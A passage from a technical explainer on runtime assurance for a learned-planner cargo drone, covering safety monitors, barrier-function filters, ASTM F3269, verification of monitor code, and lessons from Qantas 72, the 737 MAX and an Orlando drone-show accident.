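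If the monitor assumes braking of 4 m/s² and switches to the backup controller 32.6 metres from the building, but the real braking is 2 m/s², the aircraft hits the building at 10.6 m/s, 71% of its original speed. This can happen even if the monitor's code has no errors and the backup controller brakes as hard as the aircraft allows, because the guarantee holds only if the aircraft can brake at least as hard as the monitor assumes.

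A small loss of thrust can halve the aircraft's braking. To slow down at 4 m/s² without losing height, the aircraft needs a total thrust of 1.08 times its weight. If a heavy load, a weak battery and a failed motor leave it with a thrust of only 1.02 times its weight, the braking falls to 2 m/s². A strong tailwind would also reduce braking.

The maker could assume the worst case and always switch at 60.8 metres, but this would take control from the planner on approaches that were safe. It could also lower the speed limit. Alternatively, the monitor could estimate the available braking in flight from the aircraft's weight and battery voltage, but that estimate would need the same level of assurance as the rest of the monitor.

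### Filtering with a control barrier function

A switch takes all control away from the planner at once. A filter instead adjusts the planner's commands by as little as possible, and only when they would bring the aircraft too close to the limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, called h, and accept a command only if

ḣ ≥ −α × h.

The symbols mean the following:

- **h** is a number calculated from the aircraft's state. It is positive inside the set the filter protects, zero on its edge and negative outside.
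- **ḣ** is the rate of change of h, which depends on the command.
- **α** is a positive constant, in units of one per second, that limits how quickly the aircraft may use up its remaining margin.

If every command meets this condition, h stays at or above h(0) × e^(−αt), where h(0) is its value at the start. That curve approaches zero without reaching it, so the aircraft never crosses the edge. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses a more general form in which α can be any function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero.

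In the simplest version for the cargo aircraft, h is the distance to the building. If the aircraft approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. With α = 0.25 per second, the filter allows up to 15 m/s at 60 metres, 5 m/s at 20 metres and 1 m/s at 4 metres. The aircraft can still fly parallel to the wall or away from it at full speed.

The choice of α again depends on how hard the aircraft can brake. An aircraft that follows the limit exactly has to slow down at α × v. At 15 m/s with α = 0.25, that is 3.75 m/s², just within the assumed 4 m/s². With α = 0.5, it would need 7.5 m/s², which is more than it can achieve, so the proof would no longer apply.

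This filter starts to slow the aircraft at 60 metres, long before a switch would act. A better choice is h = distance − v² / 8, which subtracts the braking distance at a deceleration of 4 m/s². The filter then lets the aircraft fly closer at high speed and requires full braking only when h reaches zero. This version still needs a margin for the delay.

| | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Once, near the edge of the recoverable set | Gradually, as the margin shrinks |
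| What the planner keeps | Nothing until it gets control back | Any part of its command that meets the condition |
| What it needs | A backup controller and its recoverable set | A function h and a safe command for every state inside the set |
| Typical problem | Rapid switching back and forth | Oscillation near the limit |

For the cargo aircraft, a switch would probably be easier to certify, because its backup controller has one job and engineers can test it separately. A filter suits an aircraft that must fly close to its limits for long periods.

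### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known as F3269, sets requirements for this kind of architecture. ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it mainly for drones. It applies to any "complex function" that has not been through the usual assurance process, such as a neural network or an automotive part without aviation paperwork.

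| Part | Main requirement | Example on the cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Check all data before the other parts use them | Reject a distance that is not a number or that jumps by 50 m between readings |
| Safety monitor | Detect that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state, and select one source of commands | Compare the distance to the building with the stopping distance |
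| Switch | Pass on exactly one source at all times, and obey only the monitor | Never mix the setpoints of the planner and the backup controller |
| Recovery function | Have a command ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its bounds | Brake and hover |

ASTM distinguishes the bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, where the monitor acts. For the office block, the bound is the wall and the threshold is 32.6 metres in front of it. The developer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during the switch, and detect failures in the monitor, switch and backup controller.

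The developer must also work out the coverage, which is the range of conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a backup controller can also deal with it. Suppose heavy rain reduces the range of the aircraft's obstacle sensor to 40 metres. If the aircraft can brake at 4 m/s², it can stop within that distance from 15 m/s. If it can brake at 2 m/s², it can do so only from about 12 m/s, and faster flight in that rain is outside the coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues say developers must close such gaps with another monitor or backup controller, or forbid operation there.

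This is probably the standard's most useful requirement, because it identifies the conditions in which nobody has shown that the rescue works. Under the standard, the developer establishes the braking, delays and sensor range, and the aircraft's safety assessment determines the assurance level. An authority still has to accept the result. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

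The best-known system of this kind in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from a human pilot (the unassured function, in ASTM's terms) rather than a neural network. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

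This is strong evidence that a monitor can save an aircraft when the main controller fails completely. But the ground is unusually easy to avoid, because it does not move, it is mapped, and one manoeuvre usually avoids it. The cargo aircraft has to avoid newly erected cranes, which may not be on its maps.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual takeover on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. Their filter, Guardrails, draws on the theory of control barrier functions but blends two commands instead of solving for the nearest safe one:

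command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh) inside the safe region.

Here h measures the margin the backup manoeuvre would leave, which the software finds by simulating it, and β sets how early the filter starts to act. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but λ reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

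The team flew 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual fence and a load of 4 g. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several of them. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude limits, but it exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g.

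Singletary and colleagues attribute those overshoots to their model of the aircraft, which oversimplifies the response to commands and ignores wind. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter began to act quite far from the floor. A stronger filter would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

These flights show that the method works on a full-size aircraft against a determined opponent. The filter does not depend on where the commands come from, but the flights did not test it with a neural network, which could produce command patterns that no pilot would try. Even if the fourteen successful tests had been independent, so small a sample would show with 95% confidence only that such a test fails less than about one time in five. In earlier tests that are closer to the cargo aircraft's problem, a quadrotor using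 the method stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall.

### Badly trained networks on purpose

Collins Aerospace has tested runtime assurance with actual networks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre line from camera images. The network ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Collins Aerospace. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon.

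Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance, one using GPS, one using edge detection in the camera image, and one using acceleration measurements. The system used the GPS monitor by default, and the camera monitor if GPS was missing or less accurate. If neither was available, it relied on the acceleration measurements, starting from the last good estimate. It then predicted where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped, and chose between normal speed, slow and halt.

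The slow setting is sensible because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The cargo aircraft's monitor could similarly halve the speed limit before it takes control from the learned component.

The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the runs that Cofer presents. Those runs show that the mechanism works against a known kind of defect, but they do not measure how often it would fail. Taxiing is also easier to make safe, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated learned taxiing in a project with EASA to establish regulatory requirements.

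In a later flight demonstration, Cofer and colleagues used runtime assurance software to supervise a learned planner. The network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a path around another aircraft. The software predicted the flight along both paths, compared them with the other aircraft's predicted track and selected one. The team again included a deliberately defective network. This is close to what the cargo aircraft needs, but the software got the other aircraft's position from its radio broadcasts, which buildings and cranes don't send.

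### A table of the network's mistakes

Another way to protect against a network's mistakes is to find them all before flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce the advice in two large collision-avoidance tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct advice for each mistake in a smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network's answer only if it finds no correction there.

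| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct answers from the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

These figures imply that the safety nets hold about 7,500 corrections for turns and about 814,000 for climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-only version of ACAS X would need. A less accurate network would need a larger safety net, but the two together would still give the right answer at every grid point.

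The guarantee applies only at those points, and the software rounds each real situation to the nearest one. The table for turns has only 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about one every nine degrees. The study also used simplified systems. Both aircraft in the turning problem always fly at 200 feet per second, and the researchers warn that a full version would be considerably larger.

Safety nets are a good solution when a correct table already exists and the network replaces it only to save memory. The cargo aircraft's planner has no such table. Even for the small flight controller with 15 inputs, a table would need 10¹⁵ entries at ten values per input, and someone would have to supply the correct motor commands for each entry.

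### What has to be verified, and to what level

The monitor, the switch and the backup controller need the level of the function they protect, according to Nagarajan and colleagues. For the cargo aircraft over the town, that means level A and the following work:

| Part | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|
| Obstacle sensors and position estimate | Their errors and delays stay within the limits that the monitor assumes |
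| Monitor | It switches in time in every covered situation |
| Switch | It always passes on one intact setpoint |
| Backup controller | It can stop the aircraft from any state in the recoverable set, then take it somewhere safe |
| Inner loop and mixer | They deliver the tilt and thrust that the backup controller needs |

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that if the monitor takes its obstacle positions from software that belongs to the learned planner, that software has to meet the monitor's level too. The maker would then need level A evidence for the part of the system it had hoped to leave at level C. Giving the monitor its own sensors avoids this problem.

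Hardware can provide some of the separation. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a separate hardware monitor at level B above flight software at level C and swarm software at level D. The extra equipment adds weight and draws power, so the design is meant for drones over 10 kg, and a 500 kg aircraft could carry it easily.

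### Showing that the monitor's code is correct

A monitor is usually small enough to verify with the methods that fail on large neural networks. Its requirements can be as short as the stopping-distance formula, and every line of its code can be traced to a requirement. MC/DC is meaningful for a monitor because its behaviour depends on explicit decisions.

Developers can go further and prove that the code matches its specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) does this for Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental vehicles. An engineer writes a rule in Copilot, such as sounding an alarm when the distance falls below the stopping distance, and a compiler turns it into a C program. The program has no loops or recursion and uses a fixed amount of memory, which makes it much easier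 to analyse.

CopilotVerifier translates both the rule and the C program into logical formulas that describe a single time step. It then proves that if the two start a step in matching states, they trigger the same alarms and end the step in matching states. Because their initial states also match, they match at every later step. The tool also checks that the program cannot crash, or that it crashes only where the original rule would.

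Verification uncovered several faults in the Copilot compiler, including unsafe memory use. One function, which returns the sign of a number, gave 1 for an input of zero when the specification required 0. A monitor that used this function to detect whether an aircraft was approaching a building could wrongly report that a hovering aircraft was getting closer. The Copilot developers have fixed the faults. The verifier took just under a year to build, which is modest for a tool that can check many monitors.

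Scott and colleagues distinguish between verifying a monitor, which means showing that the code does what the rule requires, and validating it, which means showing that the rule is right. CopilotVerifier only verifies. If an engineer writes 4 m/s² in the rule but the loaded aircraft can manage only 2 m/s², the proof succeeds and the aircraft still hits the building. Flight tests with the heaviest load, the weakest permitted battery and a strong tailwind would be better evidence for the number in the rule than any proof about the code.

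### Functions without a simple monitor

Monitoring works well when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. It is difficult to plan an efficient route through a town, but fairly easy to check whether the next 33 metres are clear. Other functions lack this advantage:

| Function of the network | What the monitor would have to check | Is a simple monitor possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a permitted area | Position and speed against a map | Yes |
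| Avoid mapped buildings | Distance and speed | Yes |
| Avoid new cranes and cables | Whether anything is in the way | Only if a dependable sensor can detect them |
| Command the motors | Whether the conventional loops could still recover | Partly, because the limits are complex and the time is short |
| Recognise people at a landing site | Whether the image shows a person | No, because this is the original problem |

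For a network that commands the motors, the recoverable set involves tilt and rotation as well as thrust. Suppose the conventional loops must stop the rotation before the tilt reaches 60 degrees, the aircraft is rotating at 60 degrees per second, and the switch takes 0.1 seconds. A small drone that can slow its rotation at 600 degrees per second squared will tilt another 9 degrees, so the monitor can switch as late as 51 degrees. If the cargo aircraft can slow its rotation at only 60 degrees per second squared, it will tilt another 36 degrees, so the monitor must switch by 24 degrees. That is less than the 35-degree tilt the aircraft may use in normal flight, so the monitor might interrupt ordinary manoeuvres.

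Recognition is even harder to monitor, because a monitor that could reliably tell whether a landing site was empty could replace the network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* notes that a monitor that has to decide under uncertainty may itself need machine learning, and would then be at least as hard to assure as the function it protects. The maker could avoid the problem by changing the operation, for instance by landing only inside a fenced area with a sensor on the gate.

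Some monitors check for signs that the network may be unreliable, such as an image unlike those in its training data. This can help, but the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or make an error on a familiar one. Such a monitor is better suited to slowing the aircraft down than to being the only protection against a collision.

Engineers can also train a network to act as the barrier function when they can't write one by hand. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the network during flight, and only for the states the vehicle could reach soon, which takes much less computing than checking every state in advance. Each check has to look ahead by the time needed to reach safety plus two monitoring intervals, and finish within one interval. The cargo aircraft needs about 4 seconds to stop, so at ten checks a second, each check would have to cover about 4.2 seconds of flight and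 finish in under a tenth of a second. They tested the method on a simulated satellite docking task, which has no gusts.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the aircraft interrupts its flight needlessly about every three hours. Larger safety margins make the monitor less likely to miss an impending collision but more likely to raise a false alarm, so ASTM asks developers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate.

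The harm from a false alarm depends on the backup action. A ten-second hover wastes a little energy, but an immediate landing in the town could kill someone. Suppose one in 1,000 such landings kills someone. To keep that risk below 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, EASA's draft limit for the highest-risk drones, the aircraft could make no more than one emergency landing in 100,000 hours. At the false-alarm rate above, it would make them about 36,000 times as often.

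Justified alarms count towards the same limit as false ones, because the backup action puts people on the street in the same danger whether or not the alarm was justified. With this backup action, the planner could require intervention at most once in 100,000 hours. A backup controller that flies to a prepared landing site would allow many more interventions, since each would be far less dangerous.

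The monitor must also avoid returning control to the planner too soon. If it takes over at 32.6 metres and gives control back at 33, a planner whose path still runs through the building will immediately steer towards it again. ASTM tells developers to prevent such rapid switching. The monitor could require a new path that stays at least 50 metres from the building, or leave the backup controller in command after a second intervention. ASTM also says that developers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. If the planner needed frequent interventions, the backup controller would become the aircraft's normal controller, which its designers did not intend.

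## How can an aircraft be lost while its inner loop works as specified?

Suppose the maker of the cargo aircraft has produced level A evidence for the inner loop and isolated it in its own partition, so no other program can overwrite its memory or take its processor time. The evidence shows that the estimated attitude will follow the attitude setpoint, as long as the setpoint changes slowly enough and the motors have thrust to spare. The aircraft can still crash if the setpoint or the estimate is wrong, if the planner changes the setpoint too quickly, if the motors are already at their limit, or if the monitor switches to the backup controller too late.

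### A setpoint that is valid but wrong

An inner loop controls attitude and has no information about obstacles. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a learned controller on a small quadrotor, which often drifted into obstacles. The same quadrotor also failed regularly with its conventional inner loops, after about the same flight time. It needed external position information to fly for much longer.

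A planner is supposed to supply the information about the surroundings that the inner loop lacks, but if the planner sends a position inside a building, PX4 will fly to it. The remote pilot's screen shows the aircraft following its path closely until the impact, and an alarm for large tracking errors would not go off because the errors stay small.

A drone show in Orlando in December 2024 came close to this with conventional software. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the operator launched about 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, without sending them the file with their final flight paths. The show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees. Drones collided as they moved to their first formation, and one flew into the audience and seriously injured a child.

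A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The geofence, the boundary meant to keep the drones away from the audience, failed partly because it used the same wrong reference as the show, so the rotation moved it too close to the spectators. A looser setting than the company's standard reduced the safety area further.

People caused these errors, so the accident is not evidence of how often a learned planner would choose a dangerous path. It does show that checking a path against a boundary helps only if the boundary is in the right place. Likewise, checking a path against the cargo aircraft's obstacle map helps only if the map is correct.

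### One wrong estimate for every layer

Even with a perfect map, the monitor needs an accurate position for the aircraft. Suppose signals reflected from buildings shift the satellite position fix by 20 metres, and the planner and monitor both use it. The monitor is supposed to trigger braking 32.6 metres from an office block, but the aircraft is only 12.6 metres away when it does. At 15 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay before braking at 4 m/s², the aircraft hits the building at 12.7 m/s.

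The estimated position is 20 metres from the aircraft's true position. Based on that estimate, the planner has chosen a clear path, the monitor has applied the right formula and the inner loop has delivered the right tilt. The remote pilot's screen shows the same estimate, so nothing looks wrong there.

An error in the attitude estimate affects the inner loop more directly. If the estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, the loop can hold the aircraft at a 10-degree tilt while the estimate shows it as level. The aircraft then accelerates sideways at about 1.7 m/s². The position loop can correct for this if it has a good position estimate, but a larger attitude error may leave too little time to do so.

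A learned controller can also make the estimate worse. In the 2019 quadrotor experiments, the attitude estimates became highly inconsistent after rapid increases in throttle, which may have limited the length of the flights. Testing the estimator with a smooth conventional controller therefore doesn't show that it will work as well with a network that changes thrust abruptly.

The usual remedy is to add independent sensors and compare their readings. With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is wrong, so a third is added to let it outvote one faulty reading. This works only if the software compares the readings correctly in every situation, including just after it has rejected one.

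### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the cause to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which had begun sending short bursts of wrong values labelled as valid. These included the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

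The flight-control computers had a procedure for bad readings:

1. If all three units agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If unit 1 or 2 differed significantly from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds.
3. After that, they accepted the next values from units 1 and 2 as valid.

This handled single spikes and most repeated ones, but it failed if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended. On Qantas 72, the second spike gave an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the reading from unit 2, got 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although none was imminent.

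The captain immediately pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The pitch-down threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first one.

Taking the median of the three angles would have removed the spike, because two units were still giving normal values. Airbus used medians for most measurements, but chose an average here because of how air flowed past the three sensors. It had introduced this procedure to correct a problem that flight tests revealed in the first version. The safety assessment had recognised that a false angle of attack could push the nose down, but had not identified this way for it to happen.

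The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It classed the effect as hazardous, not catastrophic, so the aircraft was still within the permitted failure rate. More flight testing would have been very unlikely to expose the fault. The investigators thought engineers could probably have found it by examining every type of input in each mode of the procedure, especially when it switched modes.

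Airbus then redesigned the procedure so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB, *Safety issue*, 2011). The redesign does not protect against two units giving the same wrong reading, for example when ice blocks both sensors.

Qantas 72 is more relevant to the monitor than to the learned planner. False data caused a stall protection function to push the nose down and take control from a competent pilot. The cargo aircraft's monitor could likewise interrupt a safe flight if a distance sensor produced a spike. Its input checks need the same close examination, which is feasible because they have far fewer states than a neural network. The accident provides little evidence of how often a learned planner would make mistakes, because the software was conventional and nothing in it played the planner's role.

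The stall protection was also limited. It was inactive within 500 feet of the ground, and it was expected to drop part of its protection after two pitch-downs. Similar limits on the cargo aircraft would help if its monitor were faulty, but they could also keep a correct monitor from braking hard enough to avoid a building.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and the wrong hazard class

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, crashed after a similar sensor problem, killing all 346 people on board. Both had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. It did this when the angle of attack became too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted.

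According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which relied on the preliminary accident reports, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight, and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. The pilots could stop or reverse each stabiliser movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

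Boeing had classed unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, the class that allows about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. Its assessment assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving and correct it. To test this, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator and watched how pilots responded. The tests left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, such as the control column vibrating to warn of a stall and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagree. On the real flights, pilots faced all of these at once.

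Boeing had based its hazard class on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. The assumption had some merit. The crew of the accident aircraft's previous Lion Air flight had the same problem, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. But they were the only one of the three crews with this problem to do so.

MCAS did what its requirements specified, so developing its code to Level A would not have solved the problem. Classifying its failure as catastrophic would have had more effect, because certification rules do not allow a single failure, such as one faulty sensor, to cause a catastrophe. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

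In a congressional hearing reported by the aviation website Air101 (2019), FAA Deputy Administrator Dan Elwell said that the revised MCAS cannot operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can act only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the pilots can fly without it, but a multirotor can't switch off its attitude control when two attitude estimates disagree. It needs a third source or another way to tell which estimate is right.

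If the cargo aircraft's maker gives the planner's errors a mild hazard class because a remote pilot can override them, it has to show that the pilot would notice and respond in time. The tests should include delayed video, a lost position signal and every alert the fault could trigger. They should also include several errors in a row, since correcting one setpoint does not help for long if the planner keeps sending bad ones.

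The 737 MAX accidents are strong evidence about sensors and hazard classes, but they did not test whether an automatic inner loop protects an aircraft from a network. In manual flight, the pilots controlled the aircraft's attitude themselves. MCAS also followed a simple rule and always pushed in the same direction, while a planner's mistake may look like an ordinary change of route.

### A planner that is too fast for the loops beneath it

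An aircraft can also be lost because its planner changes setpoints too quickly for the loop beneath it, even when the sensors and destination are correct. The planner, like each conventional loop, has to be slower than the loop beneath it. A loop's bandwidth is defined by the fastest setpoint changes it can still follow reasonably well. If the planner's setpoint changes come too close to that limit, the aircraft overshoots its target and may start to oscillate.

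A simple model shows why. Suppose the planner sees a position error and asks for a velocity of K times that error. The conventional loops need a time τ to complete 63% of a change in velocity. The position error x then follows

τẍ + ẋ + Kx = 0,

where ẋ is its rate of change and ẍ is the rate of change of ẋ. The aircraft approaches its target without overshooting if Kτ is no more than 0.25. With τ = 1 second, a 1-metre correction would go like this:

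| K per second | Planner's speed compared with the loops beneath | Overshoot with no delay | Effect of a half-second delay in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Four times slower | None | Almost no overshoot |
| 1 | The same | 16 cm | Larger swings that die away |
| 4 | Four times faster | 44 cm | Swings that keep growing |

With the half-second delay, the swings start to grow once K exceeds about 2.2 per second. PX4's speed and tilt limits would eventually cap them, but by then the aircraft could be swinging several metres from side to side next to a wall. This could happen even if the planner, velocity loop and inner loop had each passed their own tests.

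A remote pilot would see the aircraft rocking around its path, perhaps only when a heavy load slows its response. The maker can reduce the risk by smoothing the planner's commands or limiting how quickly they change. But smoothing adds delay, so the aircraft would also react later to an obstacle such as a crane. The maker would have to test the complete system with the heaviest load and the longest delays.

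A network is harder to check in this respect than the formula because it has no single K, so it may react weakly to most errors and very strongly to a few. In an extreme example, a tiny change in the inputs to the Boeing collision-avoidance network switched its output from a hard left turn to a right turn.

Training can account for the lower loops if the simulator includes them. *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) trains one network to command thrust and body rates, using a simple model of the inner loop's delay. The network's timing may be wrong if the real loop responds differently from the model.

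An inner loop can still help a network. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) found that networks that commanded body rates and total thrust coped better with the change from simulation to real flight than networks that commanded each rotor. One of them flew a real quadrotor at more than 45 km/h. A conventional body-rate loop can correct some differences between simulated and real motors, but the network above it still has to suit the loop's speed.

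More recent flights show how hard it can be to identify the cause of a failure. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a network used camera images to fly a quadrotor through a moving gap, again by commanding thrust and body rates. It succeeded in eight of the ten flights the researchers could verify. With so few flights, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 49% and 94%.

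Success fell as the tests became more realistic, mainly because of differences in how the aircraft and the gap moved and noisier camera data. The researchers could not determine why the two real flights failed. In both, the gap's movement was within the range of the successful flights. These results support further development, but a safety case would need to distinguish between planning errors, poor estimates and control problems, because each needs a different remedy.

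### No thrust left to correct the tilt

The inner loop can also send the right command to motors that cannot carry it out, which is called saturation. A multirotor tilted by θ needs a total thrust equal to its weight divided by cos θ to hold its height. The table shows the share of available thrust this requires for an aircraft whose motors can lift twice its weight, and for one whose motors can lift only 1.3 times its weight because of a heavy load or a weak battery.

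| Tilt | Motors can lift 2 times the weight | Motors can lift 1.3 times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 77% |
| 35 degrees | 61% | 94% |
| 45 degrees | 71% | 109%, so it loses height |
| 60 degrees | 100% | 154%, so it loses height |

An aircraft with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 needs full thrust to hold altitude at a 60-degree tilt. If a gust then tips it further, the inner loop commands the motors on one side to speed up and those on the other to slow down, but the motors that should speed up are already at full power. The mixer can slow the others, which corrects the tilt but reduces lift, or keep all the motors at full power and leave the tilt uncorrected.

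If the inner loop cuts the thrust on one side by 20%, total thrust falls by 10% and the aircraft begins to fall at about 1 m/s². This is usually better than keeping full power, which could let a gust turn the aircraft over, and the aircraft needs less thrust as it returns to level. As *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* points out, the lowest-level controller determines which motor reaches its limit. A planner that sends positions or velocities does not control this directly.

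*Quad-LCD* (Srikanthan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such a loss with a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. The planner produced a path that was too aggressive for the motors, and the quadrotor crashed. Both the planner and the controllers were conventional, so this kind of failure does not require a neural network.

As a remedy, the researchers trained a network to predict how badly the controllers would follow a path, then made the planner avoid paths with a large predicted error. They trained the network on simulated flights along 200,000 paths. In simulated tests with 100 tasks for each method, 41% of flights crashed with the conventional planner, compared with 6% when the planner used these predictions. The researchers counted any flight that strayed more than 1.5 metres from its path as a crash, which means many of the flights counted as crashes might not have hit the ground.

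Srikanthan and colleagues also tested a network trained by reinforcement learning to fly the quadrotor. It crashed in 47% of tasks without simulated motor noise and in all of them with it. But they had trained it without the noise, so the result is weak evidence against learned controllers in general. Their successful planner still crashed in 6% of tasks, and it relies on predictions from a network that would also need evidence in a certified aircraft.

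A conventional tilt limit is easier to verify. Suppose the cargo aircraft must always keep 20% of its thrust in reserve. It can then tilt up to 51 degrees if its motors can lift twice its weight, but only 16 degrees if they can lift 1.3 times that weight. PX4's 35-degree setting would be safe in the first case but leave almost no reserve in the second, so the limit would have to change with the load and battery.

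That stricter limit also lengthens the stopping distance. At 16 degrees, the aircraft can brake at only about 2.8 m/s², so it needs about 45 metres to stop from 15 m/s, but the monitor allows only 32.6 metres. If the maker changes the tilt limit without changing the monitor, the aircraft will hit the building even though it stays balanced.

The 737 MAX had a related problem with control surfaces instead of motors. Repeated stabiliser movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the smaller surface they controlled by pulling on the column. Assessing one small movement did not show how much control would remain after several. The cargo aircraft's maker should similarly test whole sequences of planner commands, not just the largest single command.

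### A backup that takes over too late

Even when the monitor has good data, the aircraft can be lost if the backup controller takes over in a state it can't handle. The calculation for the office block allowed 0.3 seconds before braking begins. If the planner has just tilted the aircraft 35 degrees forwards to accelerate, the backup needs another 0.6 seconds, at 60 degrees per second, to level the aircraft before tilting it backwards to brake.

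With a total delay of 0.9 seconds, the aircraft needs 41.6 metres to stop, even without counting the speed it gains while still tilted forwards. If the monitor switches to the backup controller at 32.6 metres, the aircraft hits the building at a speed of at least about 8.5 m/s. The backup controller works as designed, but its designers assumed it would start from roughly level flight.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, gives conditions that rule out such a loss. A monitor that checks the aircraft every 0.1 seconds must account for every command the network could send over the next 0.2 seconds. The designers must also count only recoverable states as safe, and for the cargo aircraft they must define these states by tilt and rotation as well as distance and speed.

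The proof in *SOTER* needs a complete list of the commands that the network can send, so it no longer applies if a software fault lets a planner that should send only positions also command the motors. The proof also assumes that the monitor and backup run on time. A delay missing from the calculation, or a failsafe that another program has deferred, could use up the whole safety margin.

An aircraft can enter a state from which no controller can recover it. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) started simulated quadrotors at random angles and speeds and counted how many touched the ground. A quadrotor that began upside down at full downward speed was impossible to save.

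The learned controller failed in 4% of the 100 attempts, while a conventional controller failed in 71%. The conventional controller used a linear model, which fits extreme angles poorly, so this does not show that PX4's loops would do as badly. But it is a reason not to assume that the simpler controller is always better in an emergency. A network could fly the aircraft into a state that the network could recover from but its backup could not.

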